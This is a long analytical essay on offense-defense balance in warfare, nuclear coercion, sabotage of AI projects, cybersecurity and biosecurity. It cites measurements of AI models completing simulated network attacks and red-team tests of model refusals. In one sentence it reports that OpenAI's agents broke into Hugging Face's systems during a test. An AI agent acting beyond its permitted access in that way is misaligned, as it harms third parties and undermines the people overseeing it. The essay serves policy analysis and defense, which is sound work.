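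| Files hit by ransomware, which scrambles them until the owner pays | Sometimes, but many files are useless to a thief | Yes, once the attacker is inside the network | Often, unless the owner has good backups |
| A hostage | The captor can hold the person but has little direct use for them | Yes | Only if the family or government will pay |

Destruction usually takes less effort than conquest or coercion. A raider can destroy a mill by setting fire to it, but one who wants its flour has to capture it undamaged, find someone to run it and keep the owners from coming back.

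### Safety without a shield

No country can block a large nuclear missile attack, yet hardly anyone would try to conquer a country that has nuclear weapons. Jervis explained this in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* by arguing that nobody could win an all-out nuclear war, even in the limited sense that Britain and France won the Second World War. That war left them worse off than before, but better off than if they had given way to the Nazis.

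The threat of retaliation therefore discourages conquest much as strong defenses do. In his earlier article on the security dilemma, Jervis noted that the United States spent less than 1 percent of its national output on deterring a direct attack, and that both superpowers could be secure at once.

The political scientist John Mueller thought nuclear weapons were "essentially irrelevant" to the long peace after 1945, because another world war would have been frightening enough without them. He compared the difference between conventional and nuclear war to that between jumping from the fifth floor and the fiftieth. Jervis replied that the Second World War ruined the countries that started it but not the Allies, so a state with conventional weapons can still hope to be on the side that gains. It might also hope for a quick victory, like Germany's in 1940.

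Retaliation protects a country only if enough of its weapons survive the first strike. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* that ensuring their survival is getting harder. States have protected their weapons by building many, hiding them and putting them in hardened silos. But a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and Lieber and Press put the chance at about 90 percent by 2017. If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead's success were independent of the others, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 odds and two at the 2017 odds.

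Lieber and Press also argue that better sensors make submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, but this part of their argument is more doubtful. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder and Pelopidas 2019) argued that they had given no technically valid basis for including American submarines. Lieber and Press expect the strongest countries to keep secure arsenals while weaker ones struggle to do so. If so, nuclear deterrence would favor large states, as bastioned fortresses did.

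Even a secure arsenal leaves room for smaller attacks. According to a review from Air University Press, Lieber and Press see the difficulty of deterring conventional war as one of three problems with the theory that nuclear weapons transformed world politics. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons, and Syria, which had none, nearly pushed nuclear-armed Israel off the Golan Heights in 1973. Few leaders would risk their capital over a hill or a river island, and their enemies know this. Nuclear weapons can even help with small seizures. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* suggests that victims may not resist because they fear escalation, and gives Russia's intervention in Ukraine before 2022 as an example. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) describes how Putin warned, when Russia launched its much larger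 invasion in 2022, that any outsiders who interfered would face an immediate response.

### What makes a threat pay

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In a passage quoted in the forum post *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, he imagines blocking a road with his car, which leaves the other driver to decide whether to crash. If the other driver threatens to crash unless Schelling moves, that decision is still the driver's, and the driver has to find a way to commit to it. Defenders therefore have an advantage in threats as well as in fighting, though a smaller one than a good wall would give them.

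Suppose a village has 100 tonnes of grain in its store, and storming its wall would use up 150. The well is outside the wall. It would take a raider 2 tonnes' worth of effort to get poison to the well and another 5 to use it. Losing the well would do 80 tonnes' worth of damage to the village. The raider demands 40 tonnes to leave the well alone.

| What happens | Village's reply | Raider's result |
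|---|---|---|
| The raider storms the wall | Defends it | −50 |
| The village is sure the raider will poison the well if refused | Pays 40 | +38 |
| The village sees a 30 percent chance that the raider will do it | Pays at most 24 | At most +22 |
| The village is sure, but half the time it identifies the raider and inflicts a loss of 100 | Pays 40, then retaliates if it can | −12 on average |
| The village refuses whatever the risk | Pays nothing | −7 if the raider uses the poison, −2 if it was bluffing |

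In this example, neither capture nor destruction gives the raider a net gain, but a credible threat does. The threat is hard to make credible because once the village has refused, poisoning the well uses another 5 tonnes and gains nothing, so a raider who cared only about grain would go home. But it doesn't have to be very credible. If the village weighs its losses by their probability, it would give up to 2.4 tonnes to avoid a 3 percent chance of losing the well, which is more than the raider's preparations use.

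The village must also believe that paying will save the well. If it thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the raider will poison the well anyway, the most it will pay falls from 80 to 60. If it expects the poison either way, it won't pay anything. Schelling made the same point about nuclear war, where a threat of destruction deters only if it comes with an implied promise not to destroy an enemy who complies.

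To deter a raider's demands, the village must be able both to identify the raider and to retaliate. With a penalty of 100, it has to identify the raider more than 38 percent of the time to make a successful demand unprofitable. If retaliation would also hurt the village, the raider may doubt that it will happen.

If the raider carries out the threat, a village that refuses to pay loses 40 more than it would by paying. Refusing also saves it 40 for each later demand this prevents, so refusal is worthwhile if it prevents at least two. But other villages get much of the benefit. If raiders can't tell which villages will refuse, and always carry out their threats, they stop gaining from demands only when more than about 84 percent of villages refuse. Each village would like the others to refuse, but would rather pay when a raider threatens to poison its own well.

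Schelling suggested punishing the victim for paying. A fine of more than 40 tonnes makes refusal the better choice even for a village that is sure it will lose its well, so raiders who know about the fine have no reason to come. If villages can pay secretly and are caught only half the time, the fine has to be more than 80 tonnes.

### Whether nuclear states can coerce others

The best evidence on threats between states comes from *Standoffs*, a chapter of a book on nuclear coercion by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann. It covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which states demanded a change and threatened force if they didn't get it. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand before the challenger used force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for challengers without them. When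 only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent.

After adjusting for military power, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference in how often threats by nuclear and nonnuclear challengers succeeded. Harder demands don't seem to explain the failures, since nuclear states were less likely than others to make demands about territory or leadership. U.S. threats failed to make North Korea release the crew of the USS *Pueblo* in 1968 or Iran free the embassy hostages in 1979, though releasing them would hardly have harmed either country's security.

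Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, explain this by arguing that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing things and that using them as punishment would also do great harm to the user. A state that used one to win a border dispute might face sanctions, isolation and a hostile alliance, and might destroy the territory it wanted. In the village example, this is like raising the raider's cost of using the poison from 5 tonnes to 500.

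Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion, that states with nuclear superiority are more likely to get their way in crises, and defended it on the blog Duck of Minerva. Part of the disagreement comes from the data, because he counted who came out ahead in a crisis. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, about 85 percent of the observations in the database he used contain no coercive threat.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, object to both sides. Most of the threats that Sechser and Fuhrmann counted from nuclear-armed states were nuclear only in the sense that the challenger had nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and openly or tacitly threatened nuclear use, and about 30 percent of those succeeded. The plausible successes are the American threat against Japan in 1945, a Soviet threat against China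 in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis, in which both sides got something.

They also argue that states which expect to lose a confrontation usually drop out early. Those that stay are about equally determined, so the size of their arsenals no longer predicts who will give way. Japan is an exception because it couldn't have taken account of a weapon it didn't know existed. The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026), keeps this distinction between ordinary crises and surprises. Ten cases are too few to settle much, but a new weapon that surprises its targets seems more likely to coerce them than one they have known about for decades.

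All this research is about whether nuclear weapons make a state's threats more effective. The selection argument depends on whether making threats leaves a state better off, and the evidence on that is less favorable to it. States without nuclear weapons got everything they demanded, without using force, nearly a third of the time. In the village example, a raider who succeeds only one time in five, and poisons the well the other four times, still gains 2 tonnes per attempt on average. A raider who only bluffs gains 6, at least until the villages notice the bluffing.

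### The traits that threats reward

In the earlier case, thick walls put villages that love raiding for its own sake at a disadvantage. An unprotected well can remove that disadvantage, because a raider who enjoys poisoning wells doesn't have to bluff, so villages believe the threat and pay. They also believe a raider who has nothing to lose, or who has made it impossible for himself to back down. One of Schelling's examples is a firm that hands the debts it is owed to a collection agency, so that debtors can no longer plead with the firm. Good motives can also produce resolve and commitment, but cruelty produces both easily.

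Victims of coercion also benefit from being known to refuse, because, like Retaliators among Hawks, they make the attacker's strategy unprofitable. But when a committed raider meets a committed refuser, the raider poisons the well and both lose. Once threats have stopped, villages that would give in do just as well as villages that wouldn't, so the habit of refusing can fade until threats work again. Cuckoos benefit from the same effect, known as the rare-enemy principle.

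Selection can favor destruction alone when there are few rivals, because it depends on shares of the total. If two villages hold 100 tonnes each and one uses 7 to destroy 80 of the other's, its share rises from 50 percent to 82. If a third village with 100 tonnes stays out of it, the attacker ends up with 44 percent and the bystander with 47. With more than twelve villages, the attack lowers the attacker's share. Having many independent actors thus gives some protection against spite, even without walls.

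Threats are also a problem for the strategy-stealing assumption, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's idea that for any strategy a rival could use to gain influence, others can use an analogous one. The assumption works best when one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose one group wants a world full of flourishing people, and another cares only about the size of its own territory. The second group can threaten to make the planet uninhabitable for people. The first group can build the same weapon, but its threat to use it is less believable because it cares about the people who would die. Either group can refuse to give in to threats, but the first has more to lose if a threat is carried out. Cheap defense against invasion doesn't correct this imbalance.

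### When almost anyone can destroy

Deterrence assumes a small number of attackers who can be identified and have something to lose. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what happens without those conditions. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can do little to stop individuals from preparing illegal acts and have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

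Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which take a large industrial effort to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nobody knew in advance that this was impossible.

If one adult in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be more than 5,000 such people in the world. Deterring 99 percent of them would leave more than 50. Retaliation wouldn't stop someone who expected to die, and confiscating glass and metal would be hopeless. Walls and armies might still prevent conquest in this world, but cities would soon be destroyed anyway. Bostrom proposes very effective policing and stronger global governance, which would bring back the dangers of concentrated power that cheap defense was supposed to avoid.

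The thought experiment shows only that such a technology is conceivable, not that one is likely. Malware and engineered pathogens are the usual real-world candidates, but defenders have different options against them than they would against easy nukes.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A recent proposal for AI relies on the same distinction between being safe and being able to block an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if a state came close to building AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project, because the state might dominate them if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the situation between the leading powers.

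The sabotage could start with spying and secret tampering, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and then to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state couldn't protect a project well enough against these attacks. Datacenters above ground can't survive hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still get in. Rivals could also threaten other things the state values.

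Carrying out a threat to sabotage a dangerous project makes more sense than carrying out most nuclear threats. Retaliating after a nuclear strike can't bring back a state's cities, while sabotage removes the danger, at least for a while. But the state has to judge the danger in advance. Suppose it would lose 100 if a rival's project succeeded and 20 from the response to sabotage. Sabotage is then worthwhile whenever the state thinks the project has more than a 20 percent chance of success. A state that wrongly estimates 25 percent will attack a project whose builders know the chance is 5 percent. Nuclear explosions are hard to mistake for anything else, but a training run for a dangerous system may look much like one for a commercial product.

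Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, agreed escalation steps and remote datacenters to reduce such mistakes. They don't expect deterrence to stop terrorists, so they would also restrict access to advanced chips, as governments do with enriched uranium. Restricting materials isn't an option in Bostrom's example, where they are in every kitchen.

Cheap defense would undermine this arrangement. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile defenses because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying large datacenters. If a state could easily protect a datacenter, the defenses that protect a peaceful project would also protect a bid for domination.

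## Cyber attack and cyber defense

Hendrycks and colleagues think hackers could get into a rival's AI project even if its datacenter were underground. Many military planners would probably agree, because they expect attackers to have the advantage in computer networks. In *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, Smythe describes a growing consensus among American military leaders that attackers have this advantage, but he disputes it.

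The usual argument starts from the number of things a defender has to protect. Suppose a company has 500 programs, accounts and devices that could let an intruder in, and each has a 99.5 percent chance of being secure. The chance that at least one is insecure is about 92 percent, and an attacker may need only one.

Defenders are also slow to install patches, the updates that fix flaws in software. A published patch can show attackers where the flaw was, so it increases the danger to anyone who hasn't installed it yet. A company with a 95 percent chance of installing each patch in time has only a 36 percent chance of doing so for all of the next twenty.

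Attackers are hard to identify too, since they can work from another country through other people's computers. That makes retaliation a weak deterrent, as with the poisoned well. A hacker who fails usually loses only some time and can try again the next day.

### Skills, goals and the value of an attack

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) argues that sweeping claims about the balance are misguided because it depends on the skills and technologies of particular organizations. She defines the balance as a relationship between two parties and counts what each side gains from its operations as well as what it spends.

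Suppose a thief would spend $1 million to steal designs worth $3 million to the thief, and the owner could stop the theft by spending $2 million. If we compare only spending, the thief has the advantage. But if the theft would cost the owner $10 million, the owner gains by paying for protection, and a thief who tries anyway loses the $1 million. Selection depends on these net gains and losses, so Slayton's definition suits the argument about aggression better than a simple ratio of spending does.

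Slayton's Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, attributes most of the apparent offensive advantage to attackers' simple goals and defenders' poor management. It's easier to copy some files than to keep a large network working and secure. The advantage shrinks when attackers want to break machinery. Slayton's example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it was relatively ineffective.

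Stuxnet is only one case, and its target was unusually difficult. Poor management is very common, so attackers can exploit it for a long time even if the technology doesn't favor them. Biddle's argument about armies has the same limit, since a badly trained army can still lose a position that a better one would have held. Slayton's point about skills may weaken if attackers can get those skills from AI.

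### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their effort. They began with a land invasion across a front of ten sectors, each with room for one division per side, where an attacker must outnumber the defender by more than two to one to break through. If each side has two divisions, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it puts a fifth of a division in each sector. The attacker fills two sectors, loses 0.4 of a division in each, and gets 1.2 divisions through. If each side has five divisions, the defender can put half a division in each sector, and the attacker can't break through because it can fit only one division in a sector.

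They applied the same logic to software. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. If the two sides search independently, the attacker expects to be left with A × (1 − D/N) flaws that still work. For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Working flaws left to the attacker | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one that works |
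|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 18.75 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 75 | 18.75 | 4 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | Impossible |

The attacker gains when both sides increase their effort from 10 to 50, but loses everything when both go from 50 to 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, but the number of flaws is finite, so the defender eventually finds nearly all the ones the attacker could use.

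This pattern helps explain an older dispute over whether fixing flaws does much to stop attackers. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that it does little, because attackers would rarely have found the same flaws. In the model, a defender who finds 5 of 100 flaws does remove only 5 percent of the flaws the attacker finds, but one who finds 90 removes 90 percent.

Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect every kind of conflict to work this way. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. On average, two missiles get through when each side fires ten, and twenty get through when each side fires a hundred. For fewer missiles to get through as both sides fire more, the defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would probably get in each other's way. Drones that can hover and coordinate might be able to form such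 a wall, which would eventually make large swarms better for defense.

### What the flaw count leaves out

When an attacker needs only one working flaw, the average number of working flaws is a poor measure of the defender's risk. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 99, there is still a 99 percent chance that the attacker knows the one the defender missed. A defender facing an equally thorough attacker is therefore in danger until it has found essentially every flaw. The defender is much safer against a weaker attacker, since one who finds only 5 flaws has a 5 percent chance of knowing the one that remains.

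Makers of widely used software can often outspend individual attackers, because a single fix protects all their customers. Defenders can also use several layers of protection. If an intruder needs a working flaw in each of three independent layers, and has a 30 percent chance of finding one in each, they get through less than 3 percent of the time.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model has three simplifying assumptions, and they found that relaxing them in reasonable ways didn't change the overall pattern. But the assumptions affect how soon defense gains the advantage:

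- **The two sides search independently.** If both use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If their tools find flaws in exactly the same order, an attacker who searches no harder than the defender is left with nothing. But an attacker who runs the tool a month earlier can use everything it finds for that month.
- **Nobody adds new flaws.** Suppose programmers add ten a month. If the defender finds 10 percent of all existing flaws each month, the stock settles at 100. If it finds 90 percent, the stock settles at about 11, nearly all of them new. If AI lets programmers write ten times as much code without making it any safer, both numbers become ten times larger.
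- **Each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws.** The last flaws are probably harder to find. If each unit of effort finds a fixed share of those that remain, finding 95 percent takes more than four times as much effort as finding half, and finding 99 percent takes nearly seven times as much.

The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although customers still have to install the patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on companies investing in defense. It contrasts "leading-edge" technology companies, which invest, with "trailing-edge" organizations, which may not.

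A hospital that never updates its computers could be harmed by other people's defensive work, since every published patch may reveal another way in to attackers. So the same increase in defensive effort could move software companies into the part of the table where defense wins while making the customers who are slowest to update less safe.

### Measurements of AI attackers

Garfinkel and Dafoe expected AI to act like an increase in effort by both attackers and defenders. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how quickly the attackers' side is growing. It estimates how long human experts would take on the cyber tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes.

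In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could handle was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

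These estimates are uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which makes results comparable but understates what the models can do.

AISI also tests models on "ranges", simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In May, a newer version completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

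OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In tests by an outside evaluator, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate on hard challenges was 39 percent, compared with 17 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the most difficult ones.

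AISI then built a tougher range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

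But AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the range had no security team to notice an intruder and respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. It still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without help.

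Attacks outside the laboratory have been less sophisticated so far. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that these attacks exploited old weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities beyond those of ordinary hackers, but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test.

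Finding every software flaw wouldn't stop every attack. According to the NCSC figures in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began in one of four ways, which include deceptive messages and the misuse of genuine accounts. Garfinkel and Dafoe didn't analyze attacks that rely on deceiving people, leaving them to later research, and it isn't obvious that defenders can eliminate every way of fooling people.

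### What defenders have gained

Defenders can use the same models to search their own software. In August 2025 the American defense research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws in open-source programs. The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. During OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws, which the company began reporting to the software's maintainers.

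It isn't clear how far such discoveries have reduced the total number of flaws, because nobody knows how many there are. Repairs can also lag behind discoveries, because someone has to check each report, make sure the repair doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it, and volunteers with little spare time maintain many open-source programs. But the cost of searching is no longer much of an obstacle. If 168 dollars can pay for a successful attack on a simulated company network, a real company can afford to have a model test its own network every week, though fixing what it finds may cost far more.

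*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains why defenders tend to benefit when someone discloses a software flaw. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, a patch is fairly easy to write and usually fixes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver the patch everywhere.

Early access could give defenders a head start. OpenAI first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders. It trained the public version to refuse harmful requests. In the company's tests with people trying to get around this training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These safeguards can also block legitimate defensive work.

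Defenders' head start may be short. The NCSC, citing AISI, puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, 4 to 6 months behind the best models. It expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Garfinkel and Dafoe's point about similar tools is encouraging, because defenders who search with Astra now may find many of the flaws that attackers would later find with open models. Defenders then have to install the repairs before attackers catch up. The NCSC advises organizations to install repairs within hours and to disconnect old systems they can't repair or monitor.

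In formal verification, programmers write a precise description of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code matches it, so they don't have to search for individual flaws. In 2009 a team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. The proof took about 200,000 lines to cover about 8,700 lines of code. DARPA later used seL4 in an unmanned helicopter and gave a team of hackers control of a less important part of the helicopter's software, but they couldn't get from there to the flight controls.

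At about 23 lines of proof per line of code, a program with 10 million lines would need 230 million lines of proof. AI could make this practical, since a small program can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. A proof covers only what the description includes. It usually assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it can't stop an employee from giving away a password. But attackers can't find flaws of the kinds it does cover, because the program has none.

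### How long the advantage might last

Attackers' advantage is probably temporary for widely used software with a capable maker. These programs have a finite number of flaws, the maker can search for them cheaply, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. New code could prolong the advantage, especially if companies use AI mainly to write more software faster.

Attackers' advantage will probably last longer against organizations that run old systems or can't afford a security team. Most of them won't replace their equipment before open models catch up, so the next few years may be worse for them than the last few. They could hand their security to a large provider, but they would then depend on that provider for their safety, much as lords depended on the king once bastioned fortresses replaced castles. Deception may keep working in either case.

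Some attackers profit while they have the advantage. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, a large sum for a poor state. Criminal gangs also make money from ransoms.

Spies can copy a company's designs without taking them away, though the company loses its lead. If a rival spends 1 million dollars to copy an AI system that cost 1 billion dollars to train, the victim's investment benefits them both. A wall that protects a datacenter from soldiers doesn't prevent such copying.

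Control of someone else's computers is much harder to keep than control of captured territory. The owner usually still has the machines, so it can disconnect them, erase them and restore its files from backups. An attacker's methods also stop working as defenders find and fix the flaws those methods exploit, whereas an army that wins one battle can go on to fight another. But before a flaw is fixed, the attacker can use it against thousands of targets and spread the expense over all of them, just as an army can by raiding ten villages in turn.

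So far, hacking has mostly resembled theft, spying and sabotage. It has funded criminals and at least one government, but no state has absorbed another by hacking it. This could change as people let software run more of the physical world. If robots guard a village's wall and bring in its harvest, someone who takes control of the robots gets the grain, the wall and the guards at once, and the owners may be unable to switch the robots off.

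## Biological attack and biological defense

Deaths from a disease cannot be reversed, whereas a hacked computer can often be restored from a backup. A pathogen can also spread without further effort from the attacker, because each person it infects may pass it on. Many researchers therefore consider biology offense-dominant.

Scientists can't finish a vaccine or drug until they know which pathogen it has to match, and then someone has to test, manufacture and distribute it. The biologist Kevin Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of first being sequenced. Some vaccine programs aim to have a new vaccine ready in 100 days, which would be too late against a virus that spreads that fast. Defenders also don't know which of many possible pathogens to prepare for.

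The skills needed for a biological attack are becoming more common. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) reported that undergraduates can reproduce a typical advance from a leading laboratory after about five years, and high school students after 12 or 13. He expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information they needed to start a pandemic. He added that nobody had yet credibly identified a virus that could cause a new pandemic, and he wanted governments to stop funding the search for such viruses.

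Past attacks give less reason for alarm. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist and ran a biological weapons program from 1990 to 1995, but its biological attacks, unlike its nerve gas attacks, are not known to have killed anyone. This is weak reassurance, because laboratory methods have improved greatly since then.

### Defenses that need not match the pathogen

A vaccine works against one pathogen or a few related ones, but a good respirator filters out pathogens of any kind. Esvelt's case for defense depends mostly on measures like respirators, which people can prepare before they know what the threat is.

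These measures can prevent an epidemic without stopping every infection, because an epidemic grows only while each infected person infects more than one other on average. If each would normally infect three, two independent measures that each block half of infections cut this to 0.75. Each initial case then leads to about four cases in total before the outbreak dies out. A single infection that gets past these defenses usually won't cause an epidemic, whereas a hacker may need only one working flaw. Highly contagious diseases are much harder to stop. If each person would infect 15 others, as with measles, defenders have to block more than 93 percent of infections.

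Esvelt estimated the costs and effects of four main defenses in 2022:

| Defense | Estimated cost | Expected effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment for essential workers | Under $300 per person | Prevents nearly all infections while people wear it | Nobody had yet proved that a comfortable, reliable design works |
| Sequencing all the genetic material in samples from travelers, aircraft and wastewater | About $2 billion a year, or far less for air travelers alone | Detects any pathogen that spreads exponentially | Gives a warning but blocks nothing |
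| Germicidal light in buildings | $10,000–20,000 a year per 100 square meters | Kills over 90 percent of airborne pathogens, in seconds at high doses | Nobody had measured how much it reduces infections among people |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Almost nothing for governments | Cuts unauthorized access more than a hundredfold | Works poorly if some suppliers don't screen |

Protective equipment could keep a society running during a severe epidemic. Esvelt estimates that just over 10 percent of Americans work in food, water, energy, policing, health care and critical manufacturing, and he proposes a stockpile for one person in seven. At $300 per person, the stockpile would cost the United States about $14 billion, less than 2 percent of its annual military budget. But the equipment has to reach workers in time, and they have to trust it enough to go to work.

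Sequencing could give defenders more time to respond to an outbreak. If infections double every three days, detecting the outbreak when one person in 10,000 is infected rather than one in 100 gives about 20 extra days. That is too short to develop a vaccine, but it may be enough to distribute respirators from a stockpile.

Germicidal light works without people having to do anything. Light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometers kills viruses and bacteria but hardly penetrates the outer layer of the skin or eyes. A dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimeter kills about 90 percent of the pathogens in air or on surfaces. When Esvelt wrote, one American standards body limited daily skin exposure to 478 millijoules per square centimeter. Light delivering that dose evenly over eight hours would kill 90 percent of pathogens in one to two minutes. Under a stricter international limit of 23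 millijoules, this would take 20 to 40 minutes.

Neither limit would allow enough light to protect two people talking face to face. Esvelt thinks that protection would take about 1 millijoule per second, or 60 times the American limit over a working day, although lamps could switch on only when someone speaks or coughs. He expected employers to pay for the lights because common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker per year. But an office of 100 square meters might hold ten workers, whose infections cost about $20,000 a year, and at 2022 prices the lights would have to prevent at least half of that loss to pay for themselves. Widespread use therefore seems to depend on cheaper lamps, probably LEDs, which Esvelt thought would have to become at least 50 times more efficient.

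### Screening DNA orders

Governments have recently made progress on screening. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every customer and use screening software that a federal agency has tested. Laboratory machines that make DNA must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

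The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that suppliers who serve only these buyers have little reason to pay for screening, and calls on Congress to cover the whole market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

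*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets 2030 targets of more than 80 percent of suppliers screening orders and 90 percent recognizing dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also aims for supplier policies that leave a criminal unsure who would let an order through. If 80 percent screened and 90 percent of those recognized the danger, a randomly chosen supplier would stop a dangerous order 72 percent of the time. An attacker who can't tell suppliers apart would thus probably fail at the first attempt and might be reported to the police.

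### Whether AI helps beginners

Defenders also have to consider whether AI gives more people the skills for an attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial on this question. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble some of the steps in producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

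Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The people with AI help got further through nearly all the intermediate steps, and in a statistical model that pooled the tasks, they were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so the trial is consistent with AI help causing anything from a small reduction to a large increase in the chance of success.

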